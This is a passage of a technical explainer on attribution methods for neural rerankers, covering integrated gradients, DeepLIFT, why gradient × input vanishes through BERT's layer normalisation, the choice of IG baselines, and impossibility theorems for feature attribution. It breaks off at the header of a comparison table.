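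In the toy scorer at $(1,1)$, noise occasionally pushes the sum below 1, where the slope is 4. The expected slope for each mention is practically 0 with $\sigma=0.1$, 0.31 with $\sigma=0.5$, and 0.96 with $\sigma=1$. Nothing about the reranker determines which $\sigma$ is right.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG with a straight line as the path from the baseline $e'$ to the input:

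$$A_i^{IG}=(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha$$

Both mentions in the toy scorer increase together from a baseline of $(0,0)$. The slope for each mention is 4 until $\alpha=0.5$, when their sum reaches 1, and 0 after that. The average slope is 2 and each mention changes by 1, so each gets an attribution of 2.

The two attributions add up to the score of 4, and this is no accident. Write $h(\alpha)$ for the score at point $\alpha$ on the path. By the chain rule, $h'(\alpha)$ is the sum over tokens of $(e_i-e'_i)$ times the gradient at that point. Integrating both sides gives

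$$\sum_i A_i^{IG}=h(1)-h(0)=S(e)-S(e')$$

This property is called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. Unlike a gradient norm of 2, an IG value of 2 can be read as two points of the score relative to the baseline.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the tokens. If the path raised $x_1$ fully before $x_2$, the attributions would be 4 and 0, which also sum to 4. Sundararajan and colleagues show that every path gives the right total. They prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal attributions to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

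That argument does not settle every case. Suppose a document needs two matches and its score is the strength of the weaker one, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. From a zero baseline, IG gives the whole score to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

### The IG algorithm and the completeness check

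A computer replaces the integral with a finite sum over $m$ steps:

$$A_i\approx(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial S\big(e'+\tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_i}$$

For one query and one document, the procedure is as follows.

1. Tokenize the pair, look up the embeddings $e$, and record the score $S(e)$.
2. Choose a baseline $e'$ of the same length, such as zero vectors or padding tokens, and record $S(e')$.
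3. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, build the input $e'+\frac{k}{m}(e-e')$, moving all tokens at once. Run the reranker forward and backward and store the gradient at every token.
4. Average the $m$ gradients for each token, and take the dot product of the average with $e_i-e'_i$.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with $S(e)-S(e')$. If the gap is too large, increase $m$ and repeat from step 3.
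6. Merge the fragments of each word.

With one step and a zero baseline, the formula is gradient × input. The toy scorer shows how the gap then shrinks.

| Steps | Attribution of each mention | Sum | Gap to the true difference of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 0.16 |
| 125 | 1.984 | 3.968 | 0.032 |

Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of steps at 20 to 300. The acceptable gap depends on the quantity being explained. A gap of 0.16 hardly matters for a score of 4, but it is twice the 0.08 that separated the top five pages in the chair-yoga ranking. Explaining a margin that small takes many more steps than a single-document map does.

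The check covers only the arithmetic, not whether the baseline was sensible. A small gap means that the finite sum is close to the integral in total, but individual tokens can still have errors that cancel out.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, gets a similar result without walking along the path. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and compares the two values of every unit. For a function with a single input, such as a sigmoid, it replaces the slope with a multiplier:

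$$m=\frac{\Delta\,\text{output}}{\Delta\,\text{input}}$$

One backward pass combines the multipliers the way backpropagation combines slopes, and a token's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the baseline. In the toy scorer, the sum $x_1+x_2$ goes from 0 to 2 while the score goes from 0 to 4. The multiplier is therefore 2, and each mention gets an attribution of 2, as with IG. The attributions again sum to the difference between the two scores.

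These finite ratios save computation, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that the chain rule, which holds for gradients, does not generally hold for them. Two networks that give the same output for every input can therefore receive different attributions if they compute it through different intermediate steps. This cannot happen with IG, which uses only true gradients.

Sarpong and Commey add that the close relation between DeepLIFT and IG holds only for simple networks without attention layers or skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A BERT cross-encoder has both. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and the multiplier rule above does not cover such products, so an implementation needs extra rules for them. IG is the safer choice when there is enough compute for the extra passes.

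| Method | Each mention at (1,1) | What the number means | Passes per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0 | Sensitivity to a tiny change | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | 0 | Straight-line estimate of the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.31 | Average slope in the neighbourhood | $n$ forward, $n$ backward |
| IG from (0,0) | 2 | Share of the rise from the baseline | About $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
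| DeepLIFT from (0,0) | 2 | Share of the rise, by layer-wise rules | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Deleting one mention | 0 | Effect of removing it and keeping the other | 1 forward per deletion |

For 100 candidates, gradient × input takes 100 backward passes, and IG with 50 steps takes 5,000. The steps are independent, so a GPU can run many in parallel.

### Why gradient × input can vanish in BERT

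BERT-type models have a further problem, which doesn't depend on how many mentions a document contains. Call a token's word vector $w$, its position vector $p$ and its query-or-document vector $t$. BERT passes their sum $s=w+p+t$ through layer normalisation before the first attention layer:

$$\text{LN}(s)=\gamma\odot\frac{s-\bar s}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(s)+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

The mean $\bar s$ and the variance are taken over the 768 numbers of that one token. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rescale and shift the result, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

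Leave $\varepsilon$ out for a moment. If $s$ doubles, the numerator and the denominator both double, and the output stays the same. The same is true for any positive factor $c$, so with all other tokens fixed, $S(cs)=S(s)$. A quantity that never changes has a derivative of zero. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$0=\frac{d}{dc}S(cs)\Big|_{c=1}=s\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial s}$$

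The right-hand side is gradient × input for that token, computed at the summed embedding. It is zero for every token in every document, whatever the reranker has learned.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the version with $\varepsilon$. The total of gradient × input before the layer equals the total after the core normalisation step multiplied by

$$1-\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\varepsilon+\text{Var}(s)}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\text{Var}(s)}$$

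BERT sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-12}$. If the variance is 0.0025, for example, the factor is $4\times10^{-10}$. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so the computed attributions would consist mostly of rounding error. A program that scales each heat map to its own largest value would display this error at full colour intensity.

Taking the gradient at the word vector alone avoids the zero but changes what the attribution measures. Consider one token with two-dimensional vectors, no vector $t$, and a simplified normaliser that only divides a vector by its length. Let the word vector be $(2,1)$ and the position vector $(1,3)$. Their sum is $(3,4)$, which has length 5 and normalises to $(0.6,0.8)$. If the score is ten times the first component of the normalised vector, it is 6, and its gradient at the sum is $(1.28,-0.96)$.

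- At the sum, gradient × input is $3\times1.28-4\times0.96=0$.
- At the word vector, it is $2\times1.28-1\times0.96=1.60$.
- At the position vector, it is $1\times1.28-3\times0.96=-1.60$.

The last two must cancel because the total is zero. In BERT, the attribution of a word vector is therefore always minus the combined attribution of its position and query-or-document vectors. This attribution estimates the effect of shrinking the word vector while leaving the other two in place, which is a reasonable quantity to measure. But the same word can get a different value in a different position merely because another vector was added to it. The estimate is also rough, since removing the word vector altogether leaves $(1,3)$, which scores 3.16, so the score actually falls by 2.84, not 1.60.

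Taking the gradient after the normalisation layer gives yet another set of numbers. If researchers report only that they used "gradient × input at the embeddings", readers can't tell which quantity the researchers computed.

IG can have the same problem. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that with a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps, IG attributions through layer normalisation also tend to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. As a summed embedding shrinks towards zero, the normalised vector stays the same until the embedding is minute, then changes abruptly. With the variance above, the change happens at around $\alpha=0.00002$, but a 50-step sum takes its first sample at $\alpha=0.02$ and so misses it.

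The completeness check shows the error, because the attributions sum to almost zero even though the two scores differ. A moderate increase in $m$ won't fix this, since the sum would need tens of thousands of steps. It helps to move only the word vectors and keep the position vectors fixed. In the example, IG then gives the word an attribution of 2.84, which is the true fall in score.

### Repairing the backward pass

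Ali and colleagues treat the zero as one case of a broader failure of conservation, the requirement that attributions add up to the output at each layer. Attention also violates conservation because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on those vectors, and gradient × input counts the vectors' effect both directly and through the weights. Mehri and colleagues show the simplest case of this pattern. If two quantities each satisfy conservation, counting bias terms, the attributions of their product sum to twice the product, and those of their quotient sum to zero.

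The failure occurs in trained models. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of gradient × input with the model's output for two transformers, one for movie-review sentiment and one for handwritten digits. The sums tracked the outputs poorly in both models, and in the digits model sums and outputs were almost anticorrelated.

Ali and colleagues based their repair on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backward through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to each unit's contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had shown that LRP reduces to gradient × input when all activations are piecewise linear. They kept gradient × input but treated the attention weights and the denominator of layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. This takes one extra function call in each place and leaves the model's output unchanged.

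In the two-number example, if the length is fixed at 5, the score becomes twice the first number of the sum. The gradient is then $(2,0)$, so the word's attribution is 4 and the position's is 2. These add up to 6, the actual score.

Ali and colleagues tested the repair by starting with a text of unknown-word tokens and restoring the real words, highest attribution first. They plotted the probability of the correct class as words were restored, so a larger area under the curve means that the class became probable sooner. On the SST-2 movie reviews, the area was 0.664 for random order, 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with only the attention weights held constant, 0.907 with only the normalisation held constant, and 0.908 with both. Holding the normalisation constant therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain on SST-2, though plain gradient × input was already far better than random order.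 The cancellation is exact only at the input of a normalisation layer, so gradients taken elsewhere can still give useful attributions.

A comparison across models is less encouraging. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) computed attributions for models' preference between the singular and plural forms of a verb in more than 28,000 sentences. It measured how often the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest attributions. AttnLRP in the table is a later version of LRP that does not hold the attention weights fixed.

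| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| LRP, attention fixed | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |

The plain norm did as well as AttnLRP on BERT but barely beat chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differed so much between model families. GPT-2 and Llama normalise inside each layer but also pass the unnormalised vector around the normalisation, so the exact zero derived above does not apply to their embeddings. Gradient × input still did poorly on these models. Like Yin and Neubig's grammar tests, this evidence is indirect and involves no rerankers, but it is a good reason to retest a method that works on a BERT cross-encoder before using it on a Llama-based reranker.

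Later methods differ in what they hold fixed. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the method of Ali and colleagues and a newer one called DAVE hold both the attention weights and the normalisation statistics fixed, while AttnLRP also passes relevance through the computation of the attention weights. The choice could matter more for rerankers than for sentiment classifiers, because a query word may affect the score largely by directing attention to a matching word in the document. If the attention weights are held fixed, the query word's attribution leaves out this effect.

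Researchers also disagree about how to treat position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting LRP* that leaving out the position's share violates conservation in models that add position vectors at the input, as BERT does. They therefore also calculate an attribution for each position vector. In the example, a map with only the word's 4 points would leave 2 of the 6 unexplained.

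IG uses the reranker's actual gradient, but these repairs do not, because they all hold parts of the network constant during the backward pass. Their results also depend on which parts someone chose to hold constant. Tests such as deletion are needed to judge whether the repairs are worth these drawbacks.

### Merging fragments and drawing the map

The attributions of "bi" and "king" must be combined into a single number for "biking". For gradient × input, IG and DeepLIFT, adding them is the natural choice because it preserves the total attribution, while averaging or taking the larger value does not. In their 2024 work on monoBERT, Vast and colleagues rely on the same additivity when they sum a neuron's attributions over all the tokens of a query and passage.

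Arras and colleagues note that the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm are additive, so a word's value is the sum of its fragments' values. The ordinary L2 norm is not additive, so two fragments with norms of 3 and 4 have a joint norm of 5, not 7. Because norms are never negative, adding them favours words that the tokenizer splits into many fragments. "Adversarial", which has four fragments, can outrank a more influential word that is a single token.

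Repeated words raise a similar question about whether to add attributions together. In the toy scorer, the IG values of both mentions add up to 4, which is also how much the score drops when both are deleted. Showing 2 for each mention is more useful to someone who wants to locate the evidence in the text. CLS and SEP can receive attributions too. If a program leaves them out of the display, the attributions of the visible words no longer add up to the difference in score, so it should print the total for CLS and SEP separately. With IG, these tokens get exactly zero if the baseline leaves them unchanged.

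In each of these sums, negative contributions can cancel positive ones. A token whose dimensions contribute +5 and −5 gets an attribution of 0, just like a token that has no effect. The gradient norm could distinguish these cases, so it is worth computing alongside a signed method, and it reuses the gradient already computed.

The display can hide much more. In the earlier shingles example, document B ranked below document A because "schedule" lowered B's score. Here are B's attributions, plus one for a neutral word, after three common display treatments.

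| Word | Attribution | Absolute value | Negatives set to zero | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shingles | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| vaccine | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| schedule | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Taking absolute values makes "schedule" look like weak support for the document. Setting negatives to zero, as Bakish and colleagues do in the last step of their method, makes it look irrelevant. Rescaling is worse, because it makes "the" appear to matter more than "schedule". All three hide that "schedule" counted against B, which is the one fact that explains why B came second.

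Scaling each map to its own maximum also prevents readers from comparing colours across documents. The top word gets the same brightness whether its attribution is 3.0 or 0.03. A better display uses one colour for positive attributions and another for negative, both fading to neutral at zero, with the same scale for every document in the list and the numbers printed beside the words.

The sign of an attribution needs cautious interpretation even when it is displayed accurately. Arras and colleagues tested whether tokens of the subject received positive attributions and all other tokens received zero or negative ones. No method scored above 0.61, where chance was 0.50, and they concluded that the assumption behind the test was wrong. A positive attribution for a word like "the" therefore does not by itself show that the method has failed, and a negative attribution does not mean that the word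 is off-topic. With IG, a negative attribution means that the word's change from the baseline, averaged along the path, lowered the score.

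## Choosing the baseline for integrated gradients

IG divides up the difference between the scores of the actual input and the baseline, so a different baseline gives a different explanation even when the reranker, query and document stay the same. The usual baseline in image classification is a black image. It has the right size, it shows nothing, and the straight path from it to a photograph runs through darker versions of that photograph.

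Text has no neutral baseline. A cross-encoder needs a vector at every position, so something must replace each word. Ordinary words all carry some meaning, and artificial tokens mean nothing to a reader but still have vectors that the network uses in its computation. A reranker also reads two texts, so researchers have to decide whether to replace the words in the query, the document or both.

### What each baseline explains

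The most common replacement is PAD, a token added to short sequences so that all inputs in a batch have the same length. A mask normally stops BERT from attending to PAD. IG implementations usually keep the real input's mask, so at the baseline the network attends to many PAD tokens, which it never did in training.

IG's attributions depend on which text the padding replaces, as a toy example shows. Let $q$ be how strongly the query expresses a topic, $d$ how strongly the document does, and $q\times d$ the score. With $q=2$ and $d=3$, the score is 6. If both start from zero, IG gives 3 to the query and 3 to the document. If only the query starts from zero, it gets all 6 and the document gets nothing, because the document doesn't change along the path. If only the document starts from zero, it gets all 6 instead. All three attributions are right, since the score is zero when either text is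 at zero.

*Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (Yüksel, 2025) ran IG twice on a bi-encoder, once with the query padded as the baseline and once with the document padded. If $q$ and $d$ are now the two text vectors and $q_\varnothing$ and $d_\varnothing$ their padded versions, the attributions sum to $(q-q_\varnothing)\cdot d$ for the query and $q\cdot(d-d_\varnothing)$ for the document. When the padded texts score close to zero, each sum is close to the whole score, so adding the two maps would count the score twice.

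The practice of padding comes from Zhan and colleagues, who applied IG to a BERT ranker in 2020. Accounts of what they padded differ slightly. Anand and colleagues describe an empty query and an empty document, while Vast and colleagues (2026) describe padding only the part under study, which is also the method they use.

Yüksel repeats a rule from Sundararajan and colleagues that a good baseline should score zero and convey an empty signal. Zero is a poor target for many rerankers because pairwise and listwise training don't fix the overall level of the scores. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) propose a baseline that scores exactly at the user's decision threshold, such as a probability of 0.5. In tests on small classifiers, theirs was the only one of five baselines under which the model's confidence fell steadily to zero as they removed features.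 But many inputs can score exactly at the threshold, and the computation needed for their search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, which rules it out for BERT.

A ranking has no fixed score threshold. A document moves up when it outscores the one above it, which suggests using that higher-ranked document as the baseline. By completeness, the attributions then add up to the difference between the two documents' scores, so a single run of IG explains why one outranks the other. However, IG pairs tokens by position. If the twelfth token of document A is "schedule" and the twelfth token of the baseline document B is "clinic", the attribution at that position combines the effects of removing "clinic" and adding "schedule".

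*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) supports this kind of baseline for medical data. It treats a counterfactual input, such as the same patient without the disease, as the ideal baseline and proves that baselines closer to this ideal have a tighter upper bound on attribution error. A closer baseline can still have a larger actual error than a more distant one. For a reranker, the nearest equivalent would be a copy of the document with one fact changed, which is much harder to produce than a random document.

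| Baseline | What the attributions add up to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Query and document padded | The score minus that of an empty pair | Training never covered visible padding |
| Only the query padded | The effect of supplying this query for this document | Every document word gets zero |
| Only the document padded | The effect of supplying this document for this query | Every query word gets zero |
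| Zero vectors | The score minus that of an input with no tokens | Layer normalisation makes the path abrupt |
| Common words | The score minus that of filler text | Words that coincide with the filler get zero |
| Another document | The margin between the two documents | Words are paired by position |

### Five reference documents compared

Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, tested how much the choice matters for ranking. DeepSHAP adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values, and like IG it measures everything from a baseline, which they call the reference input. They kept the query unchanged and tried five reference documents:

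- one made of out-of-vocabulary tokens, which stand for words the model doesn't know;
- one made of words with low IDF, meaning words that occur in many documents;
- one made of words with low query-likelihood scores under a language model of the query's top 1,000 documents, which makes them generic for that query;
- a random document from the collection, outside the top 1,000;
- a random document from the bottom of the top 1,000.

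The three rankers predate BERT. DRMM measures how closely query and document terms match, groups the matches into a histogram and feeds the histogram to a small network. MatchPyramid treats the grid of query-document word matches as an image and uses a convolutional network to detect patterns in it. PACRR-DRMM also starts from that grid but uses several sizes of convolution to detect matching phrases and keeps only the strongest matches for each query term.

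Fernando and colleagues explained the top three documents for each of 50 difficult Robust04 queries. For all three rankers, explanations from two different reference documents mostly overlapped by less than 50%, measured as shared words divided by all the words in either explanation. No pair of references agreed most for all three rankers. The closest pair for MatchPyramid was out-of-vocabulary tokens and low query-likelihood words, while for PACRR-DRMM it was out-of-vocabulary tokens and a random document from the collection.

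One example pairs the query "cult lifestyles" with a news report about clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. For DRMM, "cult" ranked first with every reference. It was followed by "followers", "black" and "fraternities" when the reference was out-of-vocabulary tokens, by "style", "elite" and "saloon" when it was the low query-likelihood words, and by "numbers", "english" and "college" when it was the document from the bottom of the list. A person shown only one of these lists would get quite a different idea of what DRMM had responded to, depending on which list it was.

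Fernando and colleagues tested which reference was most accurate by comparing DeepSHAP with LIME, which perturbs a document many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The table shows the share of LIME's top 10 words that appeared among DeepSHAP's top 50.

| Reference document | DRMM | MatchPyramid | PACRR-DRMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-vocabulary tokens | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.582 |
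| Low-IDF words | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.633 |
| Low query-likelihood words | 0.894 | 0.765 | 0.643 |
| Random document from the collection | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.621 |
| Document from the bottom of the top 1,000 | 0.639 | 0.759 | 0.625 |

The choice of baseline mattered most for DRMM. A document from the bottom of the top 1,000 did worst, perhaps because the first search had retrieved it for the same query. It probably contains some of the same matches as the document being explained, and these cancel out when the two are compared. For MatchPyramid, the five figures are within 0.036 of each other, even though the explanations overlapped so little. Finding 10 words among 50 is a lenient test that quite different lists can pass equally well.

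LIME is also a weak standard. Its linear models predicted the output of all three rankers on perturbed documents with over 90% accuracy, but accurate predictions don't guarantee the right weight for each word. LIME also favours short explanations, so it can drop one of two words that have the same effect. Fernando and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions because the two methods define them differently, so a word that raised the score according to LIME and lowered it according to DeepSHAP counted as agreement. They used LIME only as a proxy. The recall figures show which reference agrees best with LIME. The low overlap is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on LIME.

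### How empty is a padded pair?

Vast and colleagues chose the baseline for their 2024 study of monoBERT by measuring how much of the relevance signal each candidate removed. They took 1,000 inputs from MS MARCO, subtracted the softmax probability of "non-relevant" from that of "relevant", and averaged the result. A value of zero would mean the model is undecided.

| Input | Average difference |
|---|---|
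| Original | 1 |
| All tokens replaced by PAD | 0.21 |
| All tokens replaced by zero vectors | 0.67 |
| Only the query replaced by PAD | 1 |
| Only the query replaced by zero vectors | 1 |

Vast and colleagues describe no rescaling, so the figures appear to be plain differences between probabilities. An average of 1 for the original inputs means that monoBERT gave nearly all of these pairs a probability of relevance close to 1. The two probabilities add up to 1, so a difference of 0.21 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.6 for "relevant", and 0.67 to more than 0.8. Even the best baseline is therefore not quite neutral. One possible reason is that a padded query and a padded document consist of the same token, and a model that gives higher scores to exact matches may not treat them as empty.

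The rows with only the query replaced have an awkward consequence. The document tokens are the same at the baseline and in the actual input, so IG gives them exactly zero, and by completeness

$$\sum_{i\in\text{query}}A_i=D(\text{query, document})-D(\text{padded query, document})\approx 1-1=0$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two probabilities. The query tokens' attributions add up to almost nothing. Either each is close to zero or positive and negative ones cancel. If Vast and colleagues did divide all the figures by the original value, the total would still be zero to within rounding.

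monoBERT may still use the query. A fall in the log-odds from 10 to 6 lowers $D$ only from 0.9999 to 0.9951, and both round to 1, so the query words could account for four points of the log-odds without any visible effect on this table. This is another reason to explain the log-odds instead of the probability. It is still odd that monoBERT confidently called passages relevant to a row of padding. Perhaps it relies heavily on the passage alone, or perhaps visible padding disrupts its scoring. Repeating the check with passages that the model normally rejects would help distinguish these explanations.

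In 2024, Vast and colleagues used a baseline in which every token was replaced with padding. Their conclusions held when they tried the baseline of Möller and colleagues instead, but removing the neurons identified with that baseline changed the rankings less. Those neurons were also more concentrated in the middle layers and less in the last two.

Their 2026 method compares a relevant passage with a non-relevant one and pads either the query or the passages, but not both. Padding the passages leaves the same query and an empty passage in both baselines, so the baseline scores should be almost equal and cancel out of the margin. Padding the query leaves the two passages in place, and they may already score differently. That part of the margin is present at the baseline, so the method can't attribute it to any query word.

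### The path between the baseline and the text

Even with a sensible baseline, IG takes nearly all its gradients at points that don't correspond to real text. The two ends of the path are sequences of tokens, but the vectors in between belong to no word. At one position, for example, the path might pass through the midpoint between PAD and "yoga". Training didn't directly constrain the network's behavior at these points, so the score may vary erratically there. Completeness doesn't solve this problem, because the attributions sum to the difference in score between the input and the baseline however the score varies along the path.

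Using zero vectors in place of BERT's summed embeddings also causes the numerical problem described earlier. Because of layer normalisation, nearly all the change happens right next to the baseline, where a 50-step sum misses it. Padding avoids this problem because it leaves the position vectors in place, so the embedding doesn't shrink to zero.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, deal with a related difficulty. On image classifiers, the output often rises steeply over a short part of the path and stays flat over the rest, where the gradients are mostly noise. Their method, IDG, weights each gradient by how fast the score is changing at that point:

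$$A_i^{IDG}=(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}\,\frac{dS}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

On ImageNet, IDG outperformed IG and three of its variants for three common models, in tests that deleted or inserted the most highly attributed pixels. Walker and colleagues also state that it keeps IG's properties, including completeness, when the score never falls along the path. The formula contradicts this. Adding the attributions over all tokens gives

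$$\sum_i A_i^{IDG}=\int_0^1\left(\frac{dS}{d\alpha}\right)^2 d\alpha$$

which is generally not the difference between the two scores. In the toy scorer with two mentions of the same word, the score rises at a rate of 8 over the first half of the path and then stays flat. IDG gives each mention 16, a total of 32, although the score rose by only 4.

The square also causes problems for ranking. The total attribution can never be negative, so if a single word steadily lowers the score by 2, IDG gives it +4. Doubling every score quadruples the attributions, and subtracting the IDG maps of two documents doesn't give the map of their margin. IDG also discards any part of the path where one word raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount, even if both effects are real. Its values may be useful for ordering words, but they can't be read as points of the score.

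Walker and colleagues also used an algorithm that first runs the model at evenly spaced points to find where the score changes, then places most of the gradient samples there. With 50 samples, it gave IDG maps as good as those from 600 even steps, though it made little difference to ordinary IG. Vast and colleagues used the algorithm on cross-encoders in 2026. It would not help with a zero baseline at BERT's summed embeddings, because the change happens at around 0.00002 along the path, and even if all 50 samples went into the first fiftieth of the path, they would be 0.0004 apart.

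Discretised paths address the off-text problem more directly by replacing the straight line with a series of shorter steps through, or close to, the embeddings of real words. A path from PAD to "yoga" might pass through "exercise". The attributions still add up, because the score differences over the two steps sum to the difference over the whole path. But every word changes at once, so the text at an intermediate stop is a string of real words that nobody would write. The choice of stops also affects the result. If "yoga" passes through "exercise" in the query and "class" in the document, the path breaks an exact match that a straight line would have preserved by moving both embeddings together. The points between stops are still off-text. A method can avoid them by jumping directly from one stop to the next, but it then measures the effect of replacing words and no longer uses gradients.

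### The impossibility result

Some difficulties would remain even with a perfect baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing about how a model behaves near an input. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

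Suppose a reranker's score depends on a single feature $x$, the strength of a match, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. One reranker scores $2x$. Another rises from 0 to 3 at $x=0.5$, then falls to 2 at $x=1$. Because both scores go from 0 to 2, completeness requires integrated gradients to attribute 2 to $x$ in both rerankers. Yet a slightly stronger match would raise the first score and lower the second. The plain gradients at $x=1$, which are 2 and −2, correctly show the direction of both changes.

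The theorem generalises this. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value, and has only the attributions to go by. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that region with simple piecewise linear functions outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

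For any rule the user might apply to the attributions,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second. Each is taken for the model in the class where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that IG misdescribes any particular reranker. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also used networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets to test whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to chance almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all methods were close to chance on images. IG's results also depended on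 the baseline, and an all-zeros baseline generally did worse than one that used each feature's minimum value. LIME often failed too, which is one more reason not to treat it as the standard for DeepSHAP.

None of these tests involved text, and people usually ask what happens if a word is removed, rather than if it becomes slightly stronger. If the score were a sum with one term per word, IG with a PAD baseline would give the exact effect of replacing each word with PAD. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its baseline lies outside the region in question. But a cross-encoder's score is not such a sum. In the scorer with two mentions, IG attributes 2 to each mention, although deleting either one doesn't change the score.

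Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model on many altered inputs to answer it. This is reliable but can be slow. In their example, it takes about 20,000 evaluations to detect whether a model responds to small changes in any of 10 features with a success rate above 90%.

The counterexamples in the theorem's proof can be very simple, so *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) understates the theorem by describing it as saying that a linear explanation cannot capture a highly non-linear model. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a separate failure for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features. For a reranker, two mentions of the same word would be a natural group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different theorem, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete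 at once.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the problem lies in the axioms. They show that any complete, linear method that gives zero to features that never matter must equal gradient × (input − baseline) plus a remainder, if the model and the method are smooth enough. Their upper bound on the remainder grows with the model's curvature and the number of input values. A full BERT input has 393,216 values (512 × 768), so the bound constrains a cross-encoder's attributions very little. They keep only linearity, define attributions for very simple functions, and add these up to explain the whole model. In their two-feature example, a feature's attribution is the average output over all values of the other feature. The theorem doesn't apply to this approach because it gives up completeness, but that doesn't prove that the new attributions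 answer local questions any better.

What the user already knows about the model also matters. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be, beyond what the prediction alone reveals. For a class of functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, SHAP is informative because it reveals the function's average, but it is uninformative if the user already knows that the average is zero.

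*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) follows the advice to optimise for the question directly, by learning an order of importance for a language model's internal components. At each training step, the method picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the others with their values from a second input, and adjusts the order to preserve the model's original behaviour. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply because the method learns only an order, with no total to satisfy, and because the user chooses the loss. The method leads a benchmark for locating important components, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. They did not apply it to rerankers, where the loss could be the margin between two documents, but the user would still have to choose the second input.

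## Attributing a score to pairs of query and document words

Gradient × input and IG both give each token one number, but a document word usually affects a reranker's score because of something in the query. For example, "schedule" can raise a page's score for the query "shingles vaccine schedule" and have no effect on its score for "shingles symptoms". A fuller explanation would be a grid with a row for each query word, a column for each document word, and an attribution for each pair in its cell.

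### What single-word attributions leave out

The simplest example is a score that multiplies two numbers, $s=xy$, where $x$ is the strength of a query word and $y$ is the strength of the matching document word. With $x=y=1$, the score is 1, and removing either word or both lowers the score to 0. The gradient with respect to each word's strength is 1, so gradient × input attributes 1 to each word. The two attributions add up to 2, twice the actual score.

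IG from a zero baseline corrects the total by giving each word 0.5, but it gives the same attributions for scorers that work quite differently. The table compares three of them at $x=y=1$.

| Score | Cost of removing one word | Cost of removing both | Gradient × input | IG | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
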